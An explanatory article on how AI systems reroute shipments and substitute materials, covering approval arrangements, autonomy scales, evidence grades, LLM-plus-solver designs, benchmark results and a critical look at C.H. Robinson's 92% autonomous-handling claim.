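# Supply-chain rerouting and materials substitution by AI: what has been demonstrated and what needs human approval

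## What does it mean for AI to reroute goods or replace a material on its own?

Manufacturers, retailers and freight companies use AI software in deciding how else to transport goods when supplies run late or short, and what to use in their place. One delay can raise both questions. Suppose a ship carrying solvent to a paint factory is waiting outside a congested port, and the factory will run out of solvent before the ship docks. The firm can ask the carrier to land the containers at a different port and truck them the rest of the way, or switch a later order from sea to rail. It can also leave the shipment alone and make the paint with a different solvent.

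Supply-chain managers call the late ship an exception, meaning a shipment or order that departs from plan, for example because of delay, damage or a customs hold. The firm would probably learn of the delay through a control tower, which is software, often with a staffed team, that gathers shipment, stock and order data in one place and is used to manage problems as they arise. Rerouting means changing the path, port, carrier or mode of transport of goods already ordered or moving. Materials substitution means replacing a material, chemical or component in a product or process with another.

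A firm might hand rerouting or materials substitution to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through other software, such as a carrier's booking site. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as any compound software system that contains an AI model and acts within some environment. Under either definition, a buyer can infer little from the label about how far the system acts alone. Most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

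### Four steps in one decision

When a ship is late, a person or software must detect the delay, judge whether it matters, propose a remedy, approve it, and carry it out. Carrying out a reroute means booking new transport and correcting the paperwork. If the remedy is to substitute a different solvent, someone or something has to order it and change the recipe on the factory floor.

Research on automation has long divided the work in a similar way. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages, which are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. They argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different level within the same system. Detection covers the first two stages. The third has to be split into proposing and approving, because in a firm one party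 often draws up the remedy while another has the right to accept it.

A product sold as autonomous may automate only detecting problems and proposing responses, and the industry's terms make this hard to see. One such term is "control tower", which IBM's *What is a supply chain control tower?* traditionally defines as a connected dashboard of data, metrics and events. Christian Titze, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that the market has no uniform description of one. He listed what a good control tower lets its users do: sense, analyse, predict, solve, execute and learn. He describes execution as "leverage a collaborative intelligent response framework", which leaves open who, for example, books the truck. SAP's *Supply chain control towers* describes the process as "see, decide, act", and supply-chain executives do all three with the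 software's help. Neither Titze's list nor SAP's includes approval as a separate step.

Some newer products go further. *Growing Relevance of Supply Chain Control Towers Amid Macro Volatilities* (Luitel, 2026) describes towers that recommend a "next-best" action to a planner, and "agentic" ones that, according to their vendors, reroute shipments and adjust production schedules automatically. Research systems vary just as much. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on restocking in supermarket chains, presents a set of agents that handles a retailer's whole replenishment cycle and keeps a person in the loop. It also reviews an earlier "minimally supervised" agent framework for monitoring disruptions across supplier networks. Minimal supervision is a fairly modest claim for a monitoring system, because a false alarm does not itself move any goods.

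### Who approves, and when

A firm can arrange approval in three ways. Prior approval means the system executes nothing until a person accepts the proposal. If the agent finds space on a train for the solvent, it waits for a planner to approve the booking, even if somebody else takes the space in the meantime. Approval by exception means the system acts alone within set limits, or guardrails, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted carriers, and refers everything else to a person. The agent can book the train without asking if it costs less than the cap and the rail company is on the list. Review after the fact means the system acts and a person reads the record later. The reviewer can tighten the rules for next time but may be too late to recall this shipment.

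The first two arrangements have counterparts in the cockpit. *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, calls them management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's explicit consent to act, and management by exception, in which it can start actions by itself. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. High time pressure, a heavy workload and tasks of low importance shifted their preference towards management by exception. A freight planner with forty late shipments faces similar pressures but may not share the pilots' preferences. More than three quarters of the pilots also reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

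Feng and colleagues describe five roles for a user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Despite its name, the "approver" role is closer to approval by exception than to prior approval. The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs the user's sign-off. An "observer" can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

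*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with authority to spend a large sum on freight may still refer nearly every case to a planner. The paper classes a request for approval as a form of "consultation", in which the system remains able to do the task but someone else makes the decision at that point. Capability is distinct from both authority and autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if its designers require it to consult the user before each action. A demonstration that an agent can rebook a shipment therefore does not show that any firm lets it do so.

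A firm can use different arrangements for different decisions. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The paint factory can often cancel a train booking for a fee, but it cannot remove the wrong solvent from a finished batch of paint. That is a reason to let the agent book trains, with a person handling only the exceptions, and to have a person approve every change of solvent, at least until the firm has tested the alternatives.

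### What one percentage hides

The consultancy Accenture's report *Making autonomous supply chains real* (Blanchet, McDivitt and Meyer, 2025) rates the autonomy of supply-chain activities from 0% (fully manual) to 100% (fully autonomous) and sorts the scores into four bands. The wording in the table draws on the report and on *How AI-Driven Autonomy Is Reinventing Supply Chains*, a SupplyChainBrain article by two Accenture executives.

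| Band | Score | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 0–25% | Little; people work by hand or with older IT systems | A person |
| Automation | 25–50% | Carries out routine tasks | A person |
| Augmented decisions | 50–75% | Offers insights and recommendations, and may carry out some tasks | A person, who validates and finalises |
| Full autonomy | Over 75% | Plans and executes | The software |

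Under a literal reading of the table, a person still takes or confirms every decision at 74%, and nobody does at 76%. There is no band for approval by exception, where the software decides some cases and a person decides the rest. It is also unclear whether the top band excludes people. The SupplyChainBrain article describes it as planning and execution "without human intervention", but the chart in the report appears to include a co-pilot that supports a human in planning actions. Elsewhere, Blanchet and colleagues expect the most effective systems to keep people "on the loop" at milestones such as design, testing and checking.

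The score combines automation, which the report defines as machines replacing human tasks, with delegation, which it defines as machines replacing human decisions. If the two counted equally, a warehouse where robots do all the handling and people make every decision would score 50%. An office where software makes every decision and clerks type each one into the booking system would also score 50%. These cases are opposites in terms of human approval, because people make the decisions only in the warehouse.

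The survey behind the report combines 29 activities, from transport scheduling to field service, into a single median (16%, by the executives' own account), which cannot show whether any firm lets software reroute a container. It also doesn't distinguish a control tower that detects every delay but rebooks nothing from one that misses half the delays and rebooks the rest without human help.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing systems on a single line from human control to computer control, because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He traces the habit to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, and notes that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Shneiderman proposes two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. Software would be highly automated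 and firmly under human control if it compared every sailing and train, prepared the documents for each, and let the planner choose after seeing the costs. Trumpler and colleagues object that fixed classes are coarse and that assigning a system to one depends on judgement. They would instead record each interaction during a task and calculate autonomy from the record, so that a firm could notice if its agent began to ask less often.

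### An approved alternate and a new material

"AI found a substitute" can describe two very different achievements. In the easier case, the paint factory already has an approved alternate, a substitute that the firm has tested and authorised for this use, so staff or software can choose it without new approval. The alternate is listed in a database with the usual solvent. An agent with access to the database can find it, check stock, price and delivery date, and prepare an order within minutes. Apart from the recipe change on the factory floor, this is much like choosing another carrier from a list.

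Discovering a new material is a research project. A model may quickly rank thousands of candidate molecules by their predicted properties, but chemists then have to make and measure the promising ones, a supplier has to produce the chosen one in quantity, and the factory has to put it through qualification, the tests and sign-offs by which a firm accepts a substitute for a given use. This takes months or years, which is too slow to help with a shipment that is delayed now. An ordinary commercial solvent that this factory has never used falls in between, because it already exists but still has to pass the tests for this paint.

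People confuse rerouting goods with replacing a material because both end in a ranked list on a screen, under a heading such as "alternatives". The computing is also fast in both cases, so an announcement that reports only the computing time makes a molecule that nobody has made look as ready to use as a material already in the warehouse. Switching suppliers can also be mistaken for replacing a material. Luitel describes control towers that trace suppliers down to the bill of materials (the list of everything that goes into a product) and help a firm assess alternate suppliers. Buying the same solvent from another maker changes only the source, although the firm may still need to check the new maker's quality.

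If an agent switches the factory to an approved alternate solvent in five minutes, it can do so because chemists and managers have already tested the solvent and signed the papers. They approved a whole class of later decisions in advance, as a manager does by setting a spending cap, so the switch should be counted as a materials decision that people approved.

### Grades of evidence

Claims about all of this rest on evidence of five grades: forecast, vendor's claim, simulation, laboratory test and measured operation.

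Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention. In the same press release, Gartner advises limiting full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and there are gaps in the data. Surveys of what executives expect to gain from autonomy also count as forecasts, however many executives answered.

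A vendor's claim describes what a product does, or did for a customer, on the word of a firm that profits from selling it. The accounts of automatic rerouting that Luitel repeats belong in this category because they give no count of shipments. A claim can include a precise figure and still belong here. Blanchet and colleagues report that a consumer goods company cut its average distance per dispatch by 15%, but they do not name the company or explain how it measured the change, and Accenture sells help with such projects. The figure may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

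Researchers can observe everything that happens in a simulation and run it again. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports a simulation based on the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s, with an AI agent in place of every human player. Such a test shows how agents behave under the rules of the game, but not how they cope with a port that gives the wrong arrival date, unless somebody has written that into the rules.

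The laboratory test matters mainly for materials. Someone makes the proposed substance and measures it, which goes well beyond a computed prediction. Even if the test succeeds, the substance may not work in a factory's process or at a price the factory can pay.

The strongest grade of evidence is measured operation, meaning records from a working business, with a stated method and something to compare them against, preferably open to an outside check. For the paint factory, this might be a year's log of late shipments, showing how many the software rebooked before anyone had accepted the change and how many bookings staff later had to undo.

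## How does an AI system reroute a shipment?

A firm usually needs several kinds of program to get from a ship's position to a confirmed booking. A rule is a fixed instruction that a person wrote, such as "flag any ship that has not moved for twelve hours". A statistical model estimates a number, such as an arrival time, from patterns in past data. An optimiser, or solver, searches for the best choice within mathematically defined limits. A language model handles text and can also write database queries and code. They also make different kinds of errors. A rule misses cases that its author did not foresee, a statistical model's estimate can be off by several days, and a solver can return the exact answer to a problem that a person or a language model described wrongly.

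### From a ship's position to an empty tank

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Tracking software combines these broadcasts with status messages from carriers and ports, and uses a rule to flag any ship that stops or falls behind schedule. Language models help when the first sign of trouble is text, such as a news report about a dock strike. *Flowr* reviews a disruption-monitoring framework of seven language-model agents that detect such signals, match them to suppliers and recommend a response.

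A statistical model then predicts when the ship will arrive. *Temporal-IRL* (2025), a study of port congestion, lists earlier work that used decision trees and neural networks to predict how long container ships spend in port. *Beyond the Next Port* (2026) forecasts the later segments of a voyage, which matters if the ship stops elsewhere before the factory's port. *Travel Time Prediction in Supply Chain Management Using Machine Learning* (2026), a small project, reports an average error of 7% of the travel time. On a thirty-day voyage, that is about two days, or half the remaining supply of a factory with four days of solvent left.

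Congestion makes arrival times harder to predict. *WAY* (2025), which estimates ships' destinations from AIS data, did less well on arrival times. The paper attributes this to ships waiting because of port queues or shipment due dates, which makes the recorded times inconsistent. The ship carrying the solvent is waiting outside a congested port, so its distance and speed are poor predictors of when it will dock. The system would do better to report a range of dates with probabilities than a single date.

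Projecting the stock-out is mostly arithmetic. A rule divides the solvent in the tank by the factory's daily use and compares the result with the predicted arrival. If production varies, the daily use may come from a statistical forecast. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at the Chinese online retailer JD.com whose tasks include flagging items at risk of running out. The agent's language model sorts the planner's request into a category, breaks it into steps, and writes the database queries and analysis code. It can also call forecasting functions that the company has already validated instead of producing the forecast itself.

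JD.com's staff and their co-authors report that the agent cut weekly data processing and analysis time by about 40% and raised stock fulfilment rates by roughly 2–3%. These are the company's own figures from a working business, but they cover sales and stock planning, and no goods were rerouted. Qi and colleagues also list late, noisy and missing data among the problems of planning at this scale. For example, a week-old tank reading would give the paint factory the wrong stock-out date even if the ship forecast were accurate.

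### Where the options come from

The software needs a map of the transport network to propose another route. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) represents the network as hubs, such as ports and rail terminals, joined by road, rail and sea links. Each link has a capacity, a unit cost and a travel time. An ordinary search program can use such a map to list the paths from the ship's position to the factory. The paper instead trains a decision program for each origin and transfer hub to choose where to send each shipment next.

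Timetables rule out many paths that look possible on the map. *Adaptive decision-making for stochastic service network design* (2026) treats trucks as flexible but trains and barges as tied to fixed schedules, with uncertain travel times. If a container reaches the rail terminal an hour after the weekly train has left, it has to wait almost a week for the next one.

The map also contains only carriers that the firm knows about. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (Xu, Klibi and Montreuil, 2026) studies how a group of logistics firms could find outside carriers after a hurricane or fuel shortage. Public directories list thousands of carriers, but the firms must request a quotation to learn whether a carrier has a free truck and what it charges. In the proposed system, an optimiser works out where capacity is short, and a learned model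 ranks the carriers to ask. A language model reads the carriers' own descriptions to find out, for instance, which ones offer refrigerated transport. It makes no purchasing decisions. If it misreads a description, the firms may waste a request, but any offer must still pass later checks on capability and price.

The system made 80 requests, about 1% of the number an exhaustive search would need, and recovered 19–43% of the value that full information about outside transport would have brought. Random requests recovered 2–6%. Xu and colleagues used records of 4,509 real firms in three US regions but simulated their availability, quantities and prices, so the result shows that the search works well if carriers respond as assumed.

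### The cost formula

Once there is a list of options, the optimiser looks for the one with the lowest expected cost. In symbols, for each option *x*:

minimise E[ T(*x*) + D(*x*) + P(*x*) ], where *x* stays within the capacity and compliance limits.

T is the cost of transport, D is the cost of delay (for the factory, mainly a stopped production line), and P is any penalties, such as a customer's fine for late paint. E is the expected value, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The capacity limits exclude a train with no space left, and the compliance limits exclude any option that breaks the law or the firm's rules.

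*Data-Driven Stress Testing of Intermodal Freight Networks Using GAN-Generated Disruption Scenarios* (2026) minimises a sum of nearly this form, combining transport cost, lateness penalties and a carbon tax, with limits on the containers and vehicles that each link can take in a period. For each simulated disruption, the software changes which links are available and solves the problem again. Rerouting a real shipment works the same way, except that goods already in transit limit the remaining options.

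A spreadsheet is enough for one shipment and three options. A solver becomes necessary when many shipments compete for the same space, because the best truck for the solvent may also be the only truck for something more urgent. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to assign 3,200 shipments to 400 carriers. Each possible pairing is a separate yes-or-no decision, so there were 1.28 million decisions. The language model wrote the program for a commercial solver, Gurobi, to find the best combination.

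### The solvent case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The factory has enough solvent for four days, and a stopped production line costs $40,000 a day. If the firm waits for the ship, the solvent arrives in nine days and the line is idle for five of those days. The firm could instead land the containers at another port and truck them from there, which takes five days and adds $6,000. It could also fly in a replacement shipment, which takes two days and costs $70,000.

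| Option | Arrives after | Line stopped for | Extra transport | Cost of stopped line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 days | 5 days | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Other port, no further delay | 5 days | 1 day | $6,000 | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| Other port, 30% chance of 3 more days | 5 or 8 days | 1 or 4 days | $6,000 | $76,000 on average | $82,000 on average |
| Air freight | 2 days | 0 days | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |

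If the predicted arrival is certain, the other port is the clear choice at $46,000. But if that port is also congested, with a 30% chance of a further three-day delay costing $120,000, the expected cost rises by $36,000 to $82,000, and air freight becomes cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of delay is 20%. A system that works with a single predicted date cannot make this comparison because it has no probability of delay.

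Air freight also has slack, because a flight could arrive two days late without stopping the line.

The decision is just as sensitive to the stock figure, and a one-day error in the tank reading is enough to reverse it. If the tank actually holds five days of solvent, a container that comes through the other port on time arrives just as the tank empties, and the line doesn't stop. The expected cost of that route is then $42,000, even with the 30% risk, and flying costs $28,000 more.

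Many paint solvents are flammable, and sending flammable liquid by air brings legal duties, for example on packing and declaration, that the $70,000 does not include. These duties should be entered as compliance limits, where they can exclude the option before anyone compares prices. If nobody has entered them, the solver will treat the solvent like any other cargo and recommend the flight.

### Guardrails and booking

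Before anything goes to a carrier, rules compare the chosen option with the guardrails. This step needs no learning or judgement from the software.

The effect of a spending cap depends on when the system applies it. Suppose the paint factory lets its agent spend up to $50,000 on freight for one shipment. If the agent checks the cap after the optimisation, the solver picks air freight at $70,000, the agent stops, and a planner decides. If the cap is a constraint within the optimisation, the solver excludes air freight and picks the other port. Freight through that port costs only $6,000, so the agent books it without asking anyone, even though the expected total cost is $12,000 higher than with air freight. The cap covers only freight, but most of the cost in this case comes from the stopped line. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* examines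 financial limits in simulation.

Conventional software normally books the shipment by sending a structured request to the carrier's system and waiting for confirmation. If the carrier accepts bookings only by email or through a website, a language model can write the message or fill in the form. The carrier can still refuse. Xu and colleagues point out that truckload contracts fix a price without obliging the carrier to take the load, and that refused loads go to a spot market where rates average well above the contract rate. After a refusal, the system has to remove that option and recalculate the cost of the others, and by then the tank holds less solvent.

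Vendors often don't make clear whether their agents carry out reroutes or only recommend them. IBM's *AI agents in the supply chain* states that agents "can recommend or execute rerouting to keep deliveries on schedule", but gives no figures for how often they do either. It also calls human oversight essential for complex or high-impact decisions.

### Why pair a language model with a solver?

A language model could in principle take the whole case as text and answer "send it by air", but because it produces text by predicting likely words, its answer may exceed a train's capacity or miss the cheapest of a million combinations. A solver can prove that no better option exists within the problem as stated, but it cannot process a planner's email. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of work on vehicle routing, describes using a language model as a modeller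 to turn the description into a form that a solver can process. The solver or a search algorithm still performs the optimisation.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft uses this combination to plan deliveries of servers to its data centres. Specialists had already built an optimisation model that minimises shipping cost, the cost of missing each server cluster's ideal delivery date, and other costs, subject to many limits. When a planner asks what would happen if a warehouse closed for a week, the system adds worked examples of questions and code to the query, and the language model writes a small change to the optimisation model. The solver computes a new plan, and the language model explains the result in plain words. The company does not have to send its data to the language model.

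The paint factory could also ask what a week-long closure of the second port would cost. The language model would only need to add one line setting the port's capacity to zero for seven days, which the firm could easily check.

Microsoft's deployment used GPT-4 to answer the most common what-if questions, with about 90% accuracy. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the system saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating delivery decisions. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable here because the firm only compares the changed plan with the existing one. It would be much less tolerable if each answer led straight to a booking. The paper also outlines a rerouting case in which the software detects that a supplier's deliveries are taking longer and predicts a late arrival. A planner then asks for a new plan, which may include expedited shipments.

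The paper is much more cautious about letting a language model build the entire optimisation model from a description. In the researchers' experience, the language model could handle simple supply chains but could not reliably model a complex industrial one, and they lacked tools to check a complete model it had written.

### What newer tests add

Since then, language models have become better at writing optimisation programs. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 561 tasks, including routing, scheduling and resource allocation. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 91.3% correctly, GPT-5.5 solved 79.7%, and the weakest solved 37.1%. As recently as January 2026, *OPT-Engine* reported accuracy below 50% on the hardest benchmark of this kind, but the tasks differ, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

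The remaining errors are hard to notice. Of the 6,171 programs that the AI models wrote, 4,602 ended with the solver reporting an optimal solution, but 338 of those solutions (about 7%) had the wrong value. The solver had worked properly on a faulty formulation, for example one that lacked a required limit. If a program for the solvent case left out the capacity of the trucks at the second port, the solver would report that route as optimal with no sign of a problem. A correct formulation can also be too slow. In one task, GPT-5.5's formulation gave the right answer but took the solver about 236 times as long as an expert's, and a planner who needs the last space on a train may not have that time.

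Li and colleagues gave the models a clear description and a matching data format. Firms' data are rarely that tidy. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic by putting the numbers in separate tables, with some columns that looked relevant but were not. In other versions, the model had to calculate a missing figure or forecast it from past values. An answer scored 1 if it gave the correct cost or profit and 0 if the program failed to run, with partial credit for near misses. No model averaged more than 0.77 in any of the nine settings, and because of the partial credit, a score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the answers were right.

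In early trials, random irrelevant data did little harm, but columns with similar meanings did. A freight database might hold last year's rate, the contract rate and today's quotation, and the system has to use the right one when it reroutes a shipment. Some models forecast a value correctly but then failed to use it in the program. Many of the failures stopped the program from running, for example because it used an undefined quantity, and a crash is easier to notice than a wrong total. The tasks came from textbook-style collections, so Liu and colleagues caution against treating the scores as a measure of performance in industrial work. Neither test covers the newest models, which may do better.

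Real requests also arrive in everyday business language. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Opti-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A factory manager describes three shifts and a changeover time, then adds as an afterthought that the inspection team can handle only 200 metres of material per shift, which is a binding limit. They found that agents left out such limits, wrote code that did not match their own mathematical model, and produced reports that did not match the code. The last failure is the most serious for a firm that relies on prior approval, because the planner would read the report and approve a plan that the software had not computed.

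Asking the language model to check its own work helps only in part. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), language models can find errors in solver code but hardly ever find errors in the optimisation model behind it. In one example, the language model omitted the requirement that whatever flows into a hub must also flow out, and added it only after the researchers prompted it to identify the type of problem. *VeriSimpl* (2026), which proposes an automatic check, notes that code can run without error and still describe the wrong problem, so the user has to verify it. For rerouting, these results favour the arrangement at Microsoft, where specialists build and test the optimisation model in advance and the language model makes small changes to it.

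### A "decision engine" with little data behind it

Jingar (2026), in *Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations*, restricts the language model further, allowing it only to fill in fixed templates, for example to rank hospital deliveries first or to mark a route as risky. Rules turn these entries into numbers, a solver makes the decision, and a filter blocks any action that is too risky. Jingar reports that the system cut transport costs by 15.4% and achieved 96.4% on-time delivery, and concludes that it suits large real-world supply chains.

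The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The results come from simulated supply chains, and the preprint does not give their size, the number of shipments, the source of the data or the baseline for the 15.4% reduction. A routing system should outperform the two comparison systems at routing, because one extracts information from texts for supply-chain finance and the other is a framework for building reliable retail systems.

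The risk filter has a more basic fault. The preprint's formula for an action's risk adds the uncertainty of the demand forecast to the cost of the disruption, and neither depends on the action. As written, the formula would give the flight and the second port the same score, so the filter would have to allow both or block both. Jingar also reports that 2.1% of decisions broke the risk limits, although the filter should have blocked them all.

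## How much rerouting is done today without a person?

C.H. Robinson (2026), a US logistics company that moves goods on other firms' trucks, ships, trains and aircraft, makes the strongest claim about real freight. It says its Lean AI Planner, which coordinates a large number of AI agents, is "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments globally". In fourth-party logistics (4PL), one firm manages a customer's whole transport operation, including its other carriers. According to the announcement, the software works on a shipment from order creation to carrier payment, including routing and exceptions.

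The announcement doesn't define "handling" or give the number of shipments. If no employee touched 92% of those shipments, including the delayed ones, C.H. Robinson would be far ahead of the research systems in the previous section.

### What does "handling" count?

C.H. Robinson's own wording varies. Jordan Kass, president of Managed Solutions, the division that sells the 4PL service, writes in the company's *Lean AI supply chain orchestration* that the software autonomously "orchestrated" over 92% of shipments, "including complex scenarios such as order changes and routing disruptions". He says the figure comes from live freight, not a lab. In an interview for FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, he said the Planner drove the shipments autonomously.

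Orchestrating a shipment could mean doing all the work on it, or passing each task to the right agent or employee at the right time. In the second case, people may still have done some of the tasks. The 92% could also be a share of tasks rather than of whole shipments, although "whole shipments" fits the wording better.

These readings differ more than they seem to. C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI*, a set of company slides from May 2026, shows seven groups of agents, for quotes, orders and bookings, carrier assignment, appointments, tracking, documents, and settlement. Suppose every shipment passes through seven such steps, and a problem at one step does not make a problem at another more likely. For 92% of shipments to get through without human help, the software has to complete each step alone about 98.8% of the time. If it completes each step alone 92% of the time, only about 56% of shipments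 get through without human help.

Even on the strictest reading, the 92% figure doesn't show how much rerouting the software does, because many shipments run to plan and never need a new route. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 shipments meet a disruption that calls for one. At 92%, staff step in on 80 of the 1,000. If all 80 are disrupted shipments, the software handled only 20 of the 100 disruptions without staff. If all 80 were on schedule and staff only dealt with their paperwork, the software handled all 100. C.H. Robinson could truthfully report 92% in both cases. Kass's mention of routing disruptions suggests that the software resolves at least some of them. To measure rerouting, the company would have to count how many of the disrupted shipments the software moved to another route before any person accepted the change.

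### A percentage of an unknown number

Kass told FreightWaves that the 92% refers to shipments for Managed Solutions' 4PL customers. It therefore can't be applied to the total of about 37 million shipments that C.H. Robinson manages each year, though both figures appear in the same press release. The technology has not yet spread to the North American truck brokerage, where the company does its traditional business.

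The size of C.H. Robinson's 4PL business is hard to work out from outside. The company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists $115.4 million of about $2.73 billion in 2025 adjusted gross profit under Managed Solutions, the division that includes the 4PL service. That is roughly 4%, but the division's share of shipments may be well above that. It earns fees for managing freight, and the customer typically holds the contract with the carrier, so a managed shipment may bring in much less than a brokered one. However, Managed Solutions also sells transport software and a narrower managed service to customers who do not buy the 4PL service, and the 92% does not cover them.

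When the Planner moves a load to another carrier, the new contract may well be the customer's, so the customer has a reason to care which changes the software can make without approval.

### Which exceptions go to staff?

Neither the launch announcement nor Kass's article explains what happens to the other 8% of shipments, or what causes the software to pass one to a person. The slides partly answer this for one kind of problem, a missed pickup of a less-than-truckload shipment (one that shares a truck with other shippers' goods). An agent asks the carrier whether it collected the goods. If it did, the software records the time. If the goods were not ready, or something else went wrong, a reasoning step works out what to do next, and the diagram includes a stage labelled "Human in the Loop/Exception Management". The diagram does not show how often cases reach that stage.

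C.H. Robinson promises on its product page, *Lean AI Planner*, to resolve exceptions "without manual intervention". Further down the page, it describes a service in which AI agents and logistics professionals work together. The two statements are compatible if staff see only a small minority of cases, but a customer who read only the first might not expect people to be involved at all.

The division of work between software and staff was clearer when the Planner came out. In its launch announcement, C.H. Robinson (2025) listed shipment tracking, document processing and invoice auditing among the agents' jobs, mentioned seven control towers, and said that automation would free staff to solve complex problems. If the software now resolves routing disruptions alone, it has taken over some of the hardest work in less than a year. That is possible, given how quickly language models have improved,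 but one percentage is not enough evidence for such a large change.

People also give some approvals before a shipment exists. According to the slides, a customer's account team sets the pricing strategy that the quoting agent follows and creates a separate appointment model for each location. Kass says the system also considers a customer's routing and risk tolerance. An agent that picks another carrier within those limits acts under approval by exception, so the 92% would measure how much of the work falls within limits that people have already agreed to.

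### The annual report and the press releases

C.H. Robinson describes its technology more cautiously to the securities regulator than to the press. In its annual report, the company says its systems "help our employees" choose the mode of transport, find carriers and manage exceptions. Customers receive information on disruptions and revised arrival times so they can manage their own exceptions. The company also lists its use of AI as a business risk that could lead to consequences including litigation, regulatory scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

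The 92% figure could still be right despite the difference. C.H. Robinson filed the annual report in February 2026, before it announced the figure, and the Planner may have improved in between. Companies also have legal reasons to write carefully in a securities filing. Still, an investor who read only the annual report would think that employees handle exceptions with help from software, which is the reverse of what a shipper would conclude from the press release alone.

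The number of agents varies even more. It is more than 30 in the annual report and 30 in an interview with the company's finance chief, Damon Lee, for FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* (2026). By March, C.H. Robinson (2026) was announcing "hundreds of connected AI agents". The company may have built many more within weeks, but it seems at least as likely that it changed what it counts as an agent. In a later release about ocean freight, air freight and customs, C.H. Robinson explains that a single shipping task can require over a dozen agents, whereas in trucking one agent quotes prices for five types of shipment. A firm can raise its total by dividing the same work among more agents, so the total doesn't show how much the software decides.

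The press coverage provides no outside check on the 92% figure. FreightWaves attributes it to Kass, and Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* repeats it as fact, with no sign of an independent count. The audit of C.H. Robinson's financial statements does not cover press-release claims about how software handles freight.

In 2025 the company's operating income rose by 18.8% and its average number of employees fell by 11.5%, which FreightWaves treats as proof that the company's AI works. But the company also sold its European road freight business and cut jobs in a restructuring that year, so AI can explain only part of the change. AI could also have raised profit through faster price quotes, without rerouting anything. The 92% figure is therefore still a vendor's claim about a working business. It is more specific than most such claims, but nobody outside the company appears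 to have checked it.

### Quotes, bookings and missed pickups

The company gives more detail about individual tasks, most of which are not closely related to rerouting. The quoting agent in its truck brokerage answers customers who ask for a price. Lee told FreightWaves that the agent takes 32 seconds, compared with 17 to 20 minutes for an employee, and that the company now answers every request, up from 60–65%. A fast quote is useful to a customer looking for a replacement truck, but the customer still decides whether to ship and by which route.

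Booking is closer to rerouting, because no reroute takes effect until a carrier has accepted the new booking. Agents in C.H. Robinson's freight-forwarding division, which is separate from Managed Solutions, began to manage requests for ocean bookings in China in August 2026, and the company expects them to be working worldwide in the first quarter of 2027. Before that, digital forms and data links with customers had automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests over about ten years. Mike Neill, the chief technology officer, says automation is difficult because so many parties are involved. One customer may have 50 suppliers who each place bookings. He says more work is needed before the software automates every step.

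These figures do not contradict the 92%, which is for a different division with its own customers. But they make it harder to guess what "autonomously" means for the ocean part of the 4PL business, because the same company only recently began using AI agents for ocean bookings elsewhere. Mike Short, the president of the forwarding division, says in the release that when plans change or a disruption occurs, customers can "more quickly evaluate a new routing, mode of shipping, schedule or price". In his description, customers still make the choice after the software helps them compare options faster.

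Missed pickups are the nearest thing to a documented case of AI handling exceptions at scale. Employees used to check carriers' websites and phone their terminals to find out whether a truck had collected the goods. When they couldn't tell, they often offered the load to a carrier again, which sent another truck that might not have been needed. FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* describes two AI agents that now share this work. One contacts the carriers, and the other uses their answers to choose the next action.

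The company reports that the agents carry out 95% of the checks on missed pickups, saving more than 350 hours of manual work a day, and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. The 95% covers finding out what happened, not rerouting the load. The article does not report how often the second agent rebooks a load or whether an employee confirms its choice. Part of the benefit comes from keeping the original plan, because nobody needs to send a second truck when the software finds that the carrier has already collected the goods.

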